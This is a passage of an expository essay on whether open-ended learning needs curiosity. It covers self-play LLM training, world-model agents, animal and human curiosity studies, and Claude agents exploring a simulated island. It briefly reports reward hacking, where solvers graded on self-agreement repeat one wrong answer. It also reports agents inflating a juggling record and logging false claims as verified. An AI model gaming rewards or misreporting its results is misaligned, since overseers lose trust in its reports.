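A better reward may not be the best remedy. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the effect of the reward from that of a filter on the problems. Their model wrote short Python programs as the problem-setter and predicted their output as the solver. The filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and printed the same output on two runs. The researchers graded the solver either against the true output or by how many of its 16 attempts agreed with one another. They repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number.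 The ranges in the table cover two ways of rewarding the problem-setter.

| Solver graded on | Filter | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | Yes | 67% | 60–63% |
| True output | No | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | No | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Training was stable with the filter, even when the solver never saw a correct answer, but every Python run without it collapsed. A solver graded on agreement can earn full marks by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. For a solver graded on the true output, the problem was that unfiltered Python programs often had no single true output. Programs in the toy language always have one, and solvers graded on it stayed near their starting level without the filter. The finding that no reward is enough without a filter therefore holds for Python but not for the toy language.

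Letting even 5% of the bad programs through the filter did harm that was hard to see at first. The solver's agreement with itself began to drift away from its accuracy in training, while its test score hardly changed. The test score was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the bad programs, but it was 0.4% when the filter let through 40%.

A strict filter prevents collapse but doesn't keep learning going. In Pu and colleagues' stable runs, the problem-setter contributed new problems for about 160 steps. The solver then improved more slowly by practising on old problems until about step 440, after which it stagnated. By the end, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the training set.

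Chu and colleagues report a longer run of improvement with J-Zero, which trains the judge along with the problem-setter and the solver. It uses pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subproblems should usually beat one written in a single attempt. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and the related system G-Zero got worse after two. This fits a pattern that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Systems that train on their own output improve most where they have a reliable way to check it, such as a proof checker, and least where a model assesses itself.

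### Whether a reward for learnable problems is curiosity

A defender of the necessity claim can object that these systems have a curiosity drive under another name. The reward for a well-chosen problem comes from the learner's own successes and failures and doesn't depend on any particular task. Zhao and colleagues write that the model proposes tasks to maximize "its own learning progress". Sukhbaatar and colleagues put "intrinsic motivation" in their title, although their method doesn't measure novelty.

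G-Zero comes even closer to the classic drives. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have one model write a question $q$ together with a hint $h$. A second model answers the question without the hint, and the first model's reward is how much less likely that answer becomes once the hint is there:

$$\delta = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

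Here $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the tokens of the answer and $\pi$ is the probability that the second model gives each one. If the hint cuts every token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Huang and colleagues call this an intrinsic reward. It resembles information gain because both measure how far new information shifts a model's probabilities, but a misleading hint could also shift them.

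The objection is largely right about the system as a whole. Some part of it searches for experience that the learner can learn from, and runs go badly when that part is missing or fails. But a reward for middling difficulty can be earned without any learning. Proposing the odd-or-even puzzle would earn it forever, whereas a learning-progress reward would soon average zero and PowerPlay would reject the puzzle because the solver never masters it. Hide-and-seek is also a clearer counterexample than the problem-setting systems, because no part of it measured difficulty, novelty or progress.

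One reply to the objection is that the drive belongs to the training process, not to the solver. Bob earns reward for finishing quickly, and R-Zero's solver for matching the accepted answer. Neither is rewarded for finding problems it can learn from. Once training ends, developers can keep the solver and discard the problem-setter, just as they can keep POET's walkers without the program that chose their courses. These systems suggest that the resulting agent need not want to learn, at least for as long as their runs lasted.

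The reply works less well for *Absolute Zero*, where a single model plays both roles and learns from both rewards. The model that solves the puzzles has also learned to write puzzles that are hard for it. But it writes them when prompted, and its scores on maths and coding tests don't measure whether it would look for them unprompted.

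## Prediction in place of curiosity

The language models that write their own problems had already trained on huge amounts of text by self-supervised prediction, which needs no reward, opponent or problem-setter. A training program hides part of the data, has the model predict it from the rest, and adjusts the model to reduce its error. The hidden part is the answer, so nobody has to label the data. For a language model, the hidden part is usually the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits and 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit.

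Reducing this loss across a varied collection of text takes many skills. A model has to add to predict what follows "17 + 25 =", and working out what a computer program is for helps it predict the program's next line. The model trains on whatever text it is given. Nobody lists these skills, and the model doesn't choose which ones to practise.

### The same error as a loss and as a reward

Suppose someone shows the robot the random screen half of the time and the fixed pattern the other half. If the robot uses its prediction errors only for training, it will learn the pattern and make no progress on the screen. Half of its data is useless, but it can't get stuck at the screen because it doesn't decide where to look. If the robot does decide, and the same errors are also its reward, it will keep looking at the screen, which is the noisy TV problem. But a curious robot might also find a third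 panel that nobody shows it, which the passive robot will never learn about.

In Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model, the loss and the reward can be literally the same quantity. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version. From its memory $h_t$, the world model predicts a distribution $p$ over compact descriptions $z_t$ of the next observation. After receiving the actual observation $o_t$, it forms a corrected distribution $q$. Training reduces the distance between the two. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a variant for automated vehicles, also pays the agent that distance as a bonus:

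$$r^{i}_t = \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)$$

The world model trains to shrink this number, while the part of the agent that chooses actions looks for places where it is large.

Drives cause their usual problems even when added to a good predictor. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), one Dreamer agent fixated on walls that moved at random instead of exploring. An agent driven only by empowerment never got through a narrow passage to the rest of its world, although agents with other drives did. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) separates prediction from the drive so that researchers can compare drives fairly. Dreamer's world model learns by predicting whatever the agent has experienced, and an interchangeable module scores imagined futures to determine what the agent experiences next.

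### Human curiosity in the training data

Passive prediction may work so well because people have already looked for what was worth knowing, and text mostly records what they found. A chemist writes up a surprising reaction, for example, but not every uneventful moment in the lab. A model that learns from this writing therefore benefits from human curiosity without needing to be curious itself.

This argument is plausible, but it relies on the curiosity of the people who made the data instead of the learner's. Once a model has learned what the existing text can teach, someone or something must decide which experiment to run next. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system can keep extending its abilities through experience it generates itself once natural data has become "expensive, redundant, or exhausted".

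Another problem with the argument is that curiosity isn't the only reason people produce useful data. People write manuals, contracts and news reports because someone pays them to, and a model learns from those too. Useful data therefore shows that something steered people towards useful experience, but not that it was always a wish to learn.

### Agents that predict and then act for reward

Dreamer performs well by combining prediction with an ordinary task reward. One network estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and another learns to choose actions by practising inside the world model's predictions. The third version outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft, where rewards are rare, from scratch and without human data or a series of easier tasks.

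This Dreamer has no bonus for surprise or novelty. Besides the task reward, it gets a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. Hafner and colleagues scale down large rewards but don't scale up small ones, so when the agent is getting little reward, the randomness bonus matters more and the agent tries more varied actions. But the bonus doesn't depend on whether a place is new or whether there is anything to learn there. The result is strong evidence that an agent can explore a complicated world without curiosity, at least in pursuit of a fixed goal.

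Dreamer 4 doesn't explore during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid contractors (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally to earn more reward inside its own simulation of the game. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games. Imitation also worked better starting from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3, so the model had learned things useful for playing the game by learning to predict it.

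People made many of the choices that a curious agent would have to make. The contractors decided where to go, and Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks and gave the agent a fixed sequence of them leading to diamonds. The world model's predictions also depended on where people had already explored. In another experiment, the model learned how actions work from the game's main world and applied this fairly well to two other regions, the Nether and the End, which it had seen only in videos without any record of the players' actions. But when the researchers left out the videos of the Nether, the model predicted that region poorly.

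### Practising without reward

Rats that have explored a maze without food can find their way through it quickly once food appears. Psychologists call this latent learning. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, looked for something similar in language models. In their unrewarded phase, a model writes several answers to each question, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the training program reinforces all the answers equally without checking them. It also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original version.

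The table shows average scores, in percent, on six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

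The unrewarded phase helped every model, but it added only 0.4 to 3.1 points over training with reward alone. Even the largest gain, Qwen 1.5B's 3.1 points, is fragile, because 2.5 of those points came from solving three more problems on one competition and two more on another. The scores are also the best that each model reached, and each kind of training ran for 500 steps, so the models that went through both may have had twice as much training.

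Results varied more on tasks that involve operating a phone or computer. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model chose the right type of action 38.3% of the time before training. This rose to 67.3% after the unrewarded phase alone, 54.7% after the rewarded phase alone, and 68.5% after both. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the unrewarded phase alone added only 2 points.

The comparison with rats is weak, at least for mathematics. A rat in a maze sees corridors it hasn't seen before, while the model sees only its own answers to questions the researchers chose. Llama 8B's score on school-level maths problems rose from 23.0% to 64.4% without any feedback, which suggests it could already solve many of them and became more consistent. Xiong and colleagues prove that this kind of training can't make answers worse on average, but they assume the model has already shifted probability towards better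 tokens. The experiment shows that practice without reward can make existing abilities more reliable, but not whether such practice can produce new ones.

### Predicting what the computer will print

Prediction can also affect how an agent explores later. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Such agents usually start by imitating recorded sessions. They read both the commands and the computer's responses, but train only to predict the commands. Zhang and colleagues trained one group this way and another to predict the responses as well, using the same 50,000 sessions. Responses made up about 45% of the tokens.

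Both groups then went through the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing tasks. Afterwards, the researchers tested them on 89 new terminal tasks and 225 code-editing tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Trained to predict | Terminal, one attempt | Terminal, 16 attempts | Code editing, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Commands | 5.6 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
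| Qwen3-4B | Commands and responses | 7.2 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Commands | 12.3 | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Commands and responses | 11.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 |

The larger model became slightly less reliable on a single attempt at the terminal tasks, but with 16 attempts it solved 24 tasks instead of 21. That difference is small, and the study's error estimates cover only chance variation between attempts, not differences between training runs. The evidence that the agents explored differently is better. After reinforcement learning, the 8B model that had learned to predict responses varied its commands more, mostly in details such as file paths and settings. In one case it tried different settings for a virtual machine until it found an amount of memory that worked.

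Adding randomness to the other 8B model until its commands were equally unpredictable didn't close the gap. Training on commands alone had also made that model worse at predicting the computer's responses than it was before this training. Zhang and colleagues think that learning commands and responses together keeps useful alternatives available for reinforcement learning to build on.

Prediction alone did not produce a working agent, however. A model trained only on the responses solved no tasks, and pairing commands with responses from other sessions cut the 8B model's success rate before reinforcement learning from 7.9% to 3.7%. The successful version did not reward the agent for surprise, so better prediction made exploration more useful without adding an intrinsic motivation to explore.

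### Choosing data by what it can still teach

A predictor with more data than it has time to process needs a way to choose what to learn from. Suppose it has three texts. Its loss on a list of random digits is 3.3 bits per character, which learning can't reduce. Its loss on a familiar nursery rhyme is 0.1 bits, which can't fall much further. Its loss on a chemistry textbook is 1.5 bits, but would fall to 0.9 if the predictor learned the subject. The training program will pick the random digits if it selects the text with the highest loss, but the textbook if it selects the one with the most reducible loss, meaning the current loss minus the loss that would remain after learning.

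The critic that Bhaskara and Wang designed for curious agents does the same subtraction. In both cases, the hard part is estimating how much loss will remain. For text, a second model that has already trained on similar material can estimate this. The predictor gets no reward for choosing well, but a measure of how much it could learn now helps determine what it trains on.

In "Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data", a system creates its training data instead of choosing it from a library. It uses two small networks that start with random weights. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language that can express any computation, and the learner trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

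Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but it could have earned that reward by inserting random bytes. They settled on a reward that measures whether an output $y$ builds on what the learner has recently been learning:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\; P\odot(\theta_{\text{half}}-\theta_{\text{now}}) \right\rangle\right|$$

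Here $\nabla L$ is the direction in which $y$ would push the learner's weights, $\theta_{\text{half}}$ is its weights at the halfway point of training so far, and $P$ rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. Output the learner has mastered barely moves its weights, and random bytes move them in directions unrelated to its progress, so both should earn little reward.

The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, sound and other natural data. They had used some text and DNA to choose training settings, but the networks never trained on natural data. The learner's loss $L$ fell as the amount of computation $C$ grew, following the curve

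$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}.$$

A larger exponent $b$ means that the loss approaches its floor, $E$, faster. The exponents were broadly similar to published ones for models trained directly on each kind of data:

| Test data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Sound | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C programs | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
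| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

For web text, ten times as much computation reduces the loss above the floor by about 25%. But the floor is higher than with direct training, so similar scaling exponents don't mean similar ability. In one comparison, learners with a million parameters needed 5.34 bits per byte of web text, compared with 8 for assigning equal probability to every byte value.

The same comparison tested how much the reward contributed:

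| How the generator chose programs | Web text | Melodies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| Rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| Drop in loss after one training step | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |

The one-step drop in loss, the simplest form of learning progress, did much worse than the full reward, partly because some of its runs went badly wrong. Shuffling the rewards broke their link to which programs were useful, but the system still kept about three quarters of its advantage over random programs on text and melodies, and just over a third on images. Rewarding useful programs therefore helped, but much of the benefit on text and melodies came from other parts of the system.

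Self-play also reduced the amount of natural data a model needed later. A network trained with self-play first finished learning from images after 421 million tokens, compared with 588 million for one that started from random weights, although their final losses were close. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works for large models.

A model can learn to recognize repetition or nested structure from invented programs, but it can't learn from them which substances dissolve in water. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world have to come from interaction with that world. Prediction can replace a drive to learn from data a system already has, because training extracts what it can from the data it is given, but not a rule for getting new data. That rule may be a task reward or a person's decision instead of curiosity.

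## Studies of animals, children and adults

People are the only learners known to keep gaining new skills for a lifetime, and they are curious, as are many other animals. People and animals are therefore an obvious place to look for evidence that open-ended learning requires intrinsic motivation. To establish this, studies would have to show that people and animals explore without external rewards, and also that they would stop acquiring skills if they lost the urge to explore, which is much harder to show.

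### Animals that explore without food

In the 1950 experiment that introduced the term "intrinsic motivation", Harlow and his colleagues gave caged rhesus monkeys a puzzle made of a pin, a hook and a hinged cover. The monkeys got no reward for opening it, but they opened it and got better at it over about two weeks. When the researchers later put food inside, the monkeys made more mistakes. These results were hard to reconcile with Hull's theory that animals explore because exploring has led to food. But only eight monkeys took part, they had little else to do, and a monkey that could open the puzzle had nothing more to learn from it.

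In Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik's 1930 experiment on latent learning, rats ran through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary, reports that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until there was food.

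Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the common claim that such experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary for learning. A rat might find it rewarding just to get out of the maze. The experiment is also weak evidence for curiosity, because the researchers put the rats in the maze. A rat could have learned the layout just by remembering the corridors it passed through, much as a language model learns from whatever text it receives.

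Animals that give something up for information are better evidence. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* describes an experiment by Benjamin Hayden and colleagues in which monkeys could find out in advance whether they would get water. They chose to find out 80 to 90% of the time and even gave up larger rewards to do so. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a review by Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), stresses that monkeys want such information even when it can't change the outcome. The review also cites a study in which rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food. These results suggest that some animals value information for its own sake, although the monkeys didn't acquire a skill by finding out early whether they would get water.

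### What holds a child's attention

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, studied 42 infants aged seven and eight months. Each infant watched a patterned screen rise repeatedly to show either a toy or nothing, until the infant looked away for more than a second. The researchers used a simple statistical model to calculate how surprising each event was.

Suppose the toy has appeared four times in a row. Starting from even odds, the model now gives a probability of 5/6 that it will appear again. Its appearance would carry $-\log_2(5/6) \approx 0.26$ bits of surprise, and its absence 2.58 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when an event had very low or very high surprise. They preferred around 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a probability of about 42%.

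The effect was small. Each increase of one standard deviation in the squared measure of surprise raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, the same increase raised it by 31%.

A preference for medium surprise differs from a preference for learning progress. If the toy appears at random half the time, each event carries about 1 bit of surprise however long the infant watches. That is close to the level infants prefer, but an infant who already knows the odds has nothing more to learn. A learner that sought only medium surprise could get stuck watching a noisy TV. Kidd and colleagues leave open whether the preference helps infants learn.

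The evidence for older children is more direct. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues had 102 children guess where cartoon characters were hiding, and let them switch to another character whenever they liked. The children tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Those with a stronger preference for progress also learned better, but this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

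### Adults choosing what to learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied curiosity that lasts longer than a moment. In their online game, 382 adults guessed which of two foods a monster liked. Three of the four families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, while the fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 practice guesses for each family, the players made 250 more, choosing the family each time. They earned $1 however well they did.

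The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families, because a test would follow. They told the other group to choose however they liked.

| | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 196 | 186 |
| Time on the easiest family | 21% | 33% |
| Time on the random family | 37% | 23% |
| Mastered all three learnable families | 45% | 28% |

More than a quarter of the free group mastered everything there was to learn, though nobody had told them to. But telling people to do so raised that share considerably, even though it also led them to spend more time on the family that nobody could learn.

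To find out what guided people's choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP,$$

where $PC$ is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses and $LP$ is the change in that share between the earlier and later guesses. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ vary from person to person. For over 70% of the players in each group, this model fitted better than models with only one of the two terms, so learning progress did help to predict choices.

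That doesn't mean most people sought progress. The average weight on progress was 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. With such a wide spread around an average near zero, many players must have tended to avoid families where they were improving.

Of the players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose the families where they made the most mistakes. Players who sought progress tended to learn more, largely because they avoided the random family, but many others also mastered all three learnable families. The researchers grouped players by their choices, so other differences between the players may explain part of the gap.

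### People and agents in the same game

The monster game offers only three things to learn. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) instead used Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game where players gather materials, make tools, find food and fight monsters. They let 26 children aged eight and over and 24 adults play for up to 20 minutes without showing them a score or a goal. They also trained three kinds of artificial agent for a million steps each. One was rewarded for novelty, one for reaching varied states, and one, in the ordinary way, for the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

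The researchers then compared success with three intrinsic measures. Entropy measured how varied a player's experiences were, empowerment how much influence the player's actions had, and information gain how new the combinations of situation and action were. People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain was not consistently related to success. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information, as they measured it, by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Because entropy rose quickly and then levelled off while empowerment kept rising, the researchers propose that variety may be a useful guide early in exploration and control a better one later.

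These correlations don't show what people were trying to maximize. The measures partly depend on success, because each situation was defined by what the player was facing, what they were carrying and any improvement in their health or supplies. Making a pickaxe therefore puts a player in new situations, which can raise entropy, and lets them do more things, which can raise empowerment. Someone who cared only about making tools could score highly on both.

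Adults explored better than both intrinsically motivated agents on every score. The agent with the ordinary reward also beat those two agents on most scores, and it averaged about as many achievements per game as the adults. This isn't a fair comparison between kinds of motivation, because that agent's designers rewarded it for nearly the same achievements that the researchers counted. But the results do show that these two intrinsic drives were poor substitutes for rewards chosen by a designer who knew what was worth doing.

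The agents also needed over 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar results. But 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, and all of them presumably knew that people can cut down trees and drink water. The participants' faster learning therefore reflects their prior knowledge as well as their curiosity.

Language may have helped too. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough for their speech to be analysed, those who more often said what they wanted to do, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per game. The correlation was strong (0.8), but the sample was tiny and the adults showed no such pattern.

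### A theory that puts intrinsic motivation first

Most theories of behaviour treat exploration as a means of getting food and other rewards. Moreno-Bote and colleagues reverse this order. They argue that an animal has one permanent objective, which is intrinsic, and that hunger, thirst and particular goals arise only to serve it. In the version they favour, the objective is to keep as many different paths of action open as possible. An agent in state $s$ with policy $\pi$ maximizes

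$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)) + \alpha H(p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t))\big].$$

The first $H$ is the entropy, or variety, of the agent's actions. The second is the unpredictability of their results, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

A small example shows how such an agent would seek food. Let $\alpha$ be 0 and $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose a living animal always has four possible actions. Choosing among them at random is worth 2 bits per step, while a dead animal gets 0. If the animal wanders until it starves after ten steps, it collects about 13.0 bits. If it instead walks straight to food, it gets nothing for the first three steps, but it can expect about 14.6 bits if the food then keeps it alive indefinitely. It therefore heads for the food, although eating has no value in itself.

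Moreno-Bote and colleagues show that an animal can look curious, eat and avoid danger without having a separate reward for each. The theory also explains why an animal might stay active after meeting its needs. If its objective is variety, no amount of past variety satisfies it. In their simulation, a four-legged robot learned only to run right when rewarded for speed in that direction, but walked, jumped and turned when given the variety objective.

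The comparison is less convincing as evidence that ordinary reward leads to repetitive behaviour. Running right is a very narrow task, and the hide-and-seek agents developed a series of strategies when rewarded only for winning. Varied behaviour also isn't the same as learning. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred theory has a problem like the noisy TV, because a gambler who wanted as many different paths as possible might play an enormous roulette wheel forever.

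They also define an intrinsic reward as one that depends on the agent's own policy. By that definition, even Dreamer's small bonus for random actions counts as intrinsic. Such a broad definition makes the claim that intrinsic motivation is necessary easier to defend, but less informative about curiosity.

### From natural learners to all learners

The fact that all known lifelong learners of new skills are curious doesn't by itself show that any such learner must be. People also sleep, and the same reasoning would show that an open-ended learner has to sleep. Evidence from other mammals helps less than it seems to, because people, monkeys and rats inherited much of their brains from common ancestors and so aren't independent cases.

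A learner with limited time has to choose what to learn, so something must guide that choice. This is the usual reason given for thinking that learning depends on curiosity, but it doesn't show that the guide has to be curiosity in particular.

Comparisons between species don't show whether open-ended learning requires curiosity. Rats explore mazes, and mice seem to share the monkeys' preference for advance information, but neither keeps building new skills on old ones as people do. Curiosity could still be necessary for such learning without being enough by itself. But it can't be what sets people apart from rats, and language and teaching are better candidates.

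Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to remove a person's curiosity, keep everything else the same and see whether learning stalls. Depression dampens curiosity, according to Scientific American, but it also affects energy, sleep and concentration. In mice and monkeys, a small brain region called the zona incerta is critical to seeking novelty. Moreno-Bote and colleagues note that it is connected to areas that control movement and attention, so switching it off could impair learning for reasons unrelated to curiosity.

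Jennifer Bussell, who studies curiosity in mice, told Scientific American that a drive to gather information probably evolved because information is nearly always useful to a wild animal. An animal that stays in its burrow for fear of predators will never find out what is outside, and a built-in reward for finding out gets it to leave. Curiosity could therefore be a final motivation for the animal and still play an instrumental role across generations. As in the optimal reward problem, this suggests that curiosity is a good solution for a limited learner, but not that it is the only one.

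People also learn a great deal for other reasons. Children learn to read partly because adults have them read books in a sensible order, and adults learn trades to earn a living. In the monster game, telling people to learn increased the share who mastered everything. Curiosity isn't the only motive for discovery either, so the fact that somebody had to discover what teachers now teach doesn't show that curiosity is necessary.

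Machines can rely on outside help even more than people do. Each newborn animal has to learn most things for itself, while developers can copy what one system has learned into the next, train the new system on what millions of people have written, and choose its tasks. The evidence from animals and people is therefore most relevant to machines that must learn alone, such as a robot in an unfamiliar place.

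## Language-model agents left without a task

A language model in an unfamiliar world resembles a machine that must learn alone, although it has already learned a great deal from human writing. *Is this machine playing?* describes 13 such agents. Each used Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, running in Claude Code, a program normally used to write software. The researchers gave each agent a body on its own simulated island and left it there for 30 hours with no task, score or reward.

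### Thirty hours on an island

The island has platforms of different heights, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent reads a list of objects and their positions, and types commands to move, jump, stop, pick things up, place them or throw them. The researchers also included a hidden rule that makes new cubes appear if the rock lands hard enough.

The model's weights never changed. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the model's context, the text it can read at one time. The agent kept only its files, including a diary and notes on facts and techniques, so it could carry what it learned into the next hour only by writing it down.

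The agents built towers, climbed, invented games and drew pictures on the ground with cubes. One spent almost a whole hour spelling its name, Eko. Another laid out a new picture in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30.

Some agents also ran experiments. One threw a cube straight up during a jump and expected it to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32. The agent guessed that the cube had picked up some of its body's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown while the agent was falling should not go as high as one thrown while standing, which had reached 19.6. It reached 16.3. The guess was right, because the island's code adds 35% of the body's velocity to a thrown object. An AI coding tool had written this rule into the simulation without the researchers' knowledge. Six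 of the 13 agents discovered it, three of them within the first ten hours. None of the 26 agents running two less capable Claude models discovered it within ten hours.

Another agent recorded 50 rounds of juggling two cubes, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. It had been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It withdrew the record and managed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. The agents didn't always check so carefully. One credited the ring's long flights to aerodynamics, which the simulation doesn't model.

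### Testing what the agents had learned

To test whether the agents had gained skills or only written about them, the researchers compared them with 13 new agents with blank files. Each agent got a fresh island and one hour for each of four tasks.

| Task | After 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-cube towers | 8 of 13 succeeded | 2 of 13 succeeded |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
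| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The researchers then erased single topics from three agents' files and tested each version five times. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so an agent has to know that the rock makes cubes to build more. Without its notes on the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change. Without its notes on throwing while jumping, another agent took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it put more objects there in the other task, apparently because it went back to carrying them up.

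Some of the agents' notes were harmful. One agent had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this note, the agent built taller towers. A second agent had recorded as verified that jumping lifts the body by about two centimetres and that climbing was a dead end, and it never stepped onto a platform in 30 hours.

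These tests are strong evidence that a language-model agent can acquire skills without a programmed reward for learning. They don't show that choosing its own activities was a good way to acquire them, because no group spent the 30 hours on assigned tasks. That comparison matters because an agent given a task can also explore. One newcomer built two towers, announced that it had met the goal, and then began trying things it hadn't done yet. It noticed an extra cube near the rock and worked out where it had come from, which helped it end up with at least five towers.

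### Removing the instruction to be curious

The agents had some direction even without a task. In a file called SOUL.md, the researchers had described Eko as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of learning new things. They therefore ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter general prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities these agents took up.

This result suggests that the description of Eko wasn't what made the agents active, but the evidence is limited. Five runs can reveal only a large difference. The researchers compared which activities the agents recorded, but they didn't give these five agents the skill tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much they learned. The agents also still had the template for the notes file, which came close to instructing them to experiment by suggesting that they label unverified ideas as hypotheses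 and write down what would confirm or refute them.

The description didn't make every model active, either. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the same file but did much less than the Opus agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern on the ground. These models ran in different coding programs, which may explain part of the gap. But they had also learned from human writing, so neither that training nor a description of a curious character reliably produces the Opus agents' behaviour.

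Deleting a file can't remove any curiosity that a model has absorbed from its training text. Opus 4.7 may have learned to experiment from people's accounts of their own experiments. Observing a finished model can't show whether this happened, so testing it would require training similar models with and without such text.

The agents also didn't keep going by themselves. They often ended their turn and waited, and the program then sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The hourly resets were also necessary, because agents in earlier trials became less active after a few hours and often got stuck doing nothing.

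The runs also don't show how long the agents could have gone on learning. The researchers counted new activities against a fixed list, so the count had to level off eventually. One agent spent most of its second 15 hours arranging the same cubes, rock and ring into new patterns, such as stars and constellations. This was new behaviour, but it didn't necessarily require a new skill. But one agent first confirmed the rule about throws in hour 23, so useful discoveries hadn't stopped.

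### Changing the motivation of a whole population

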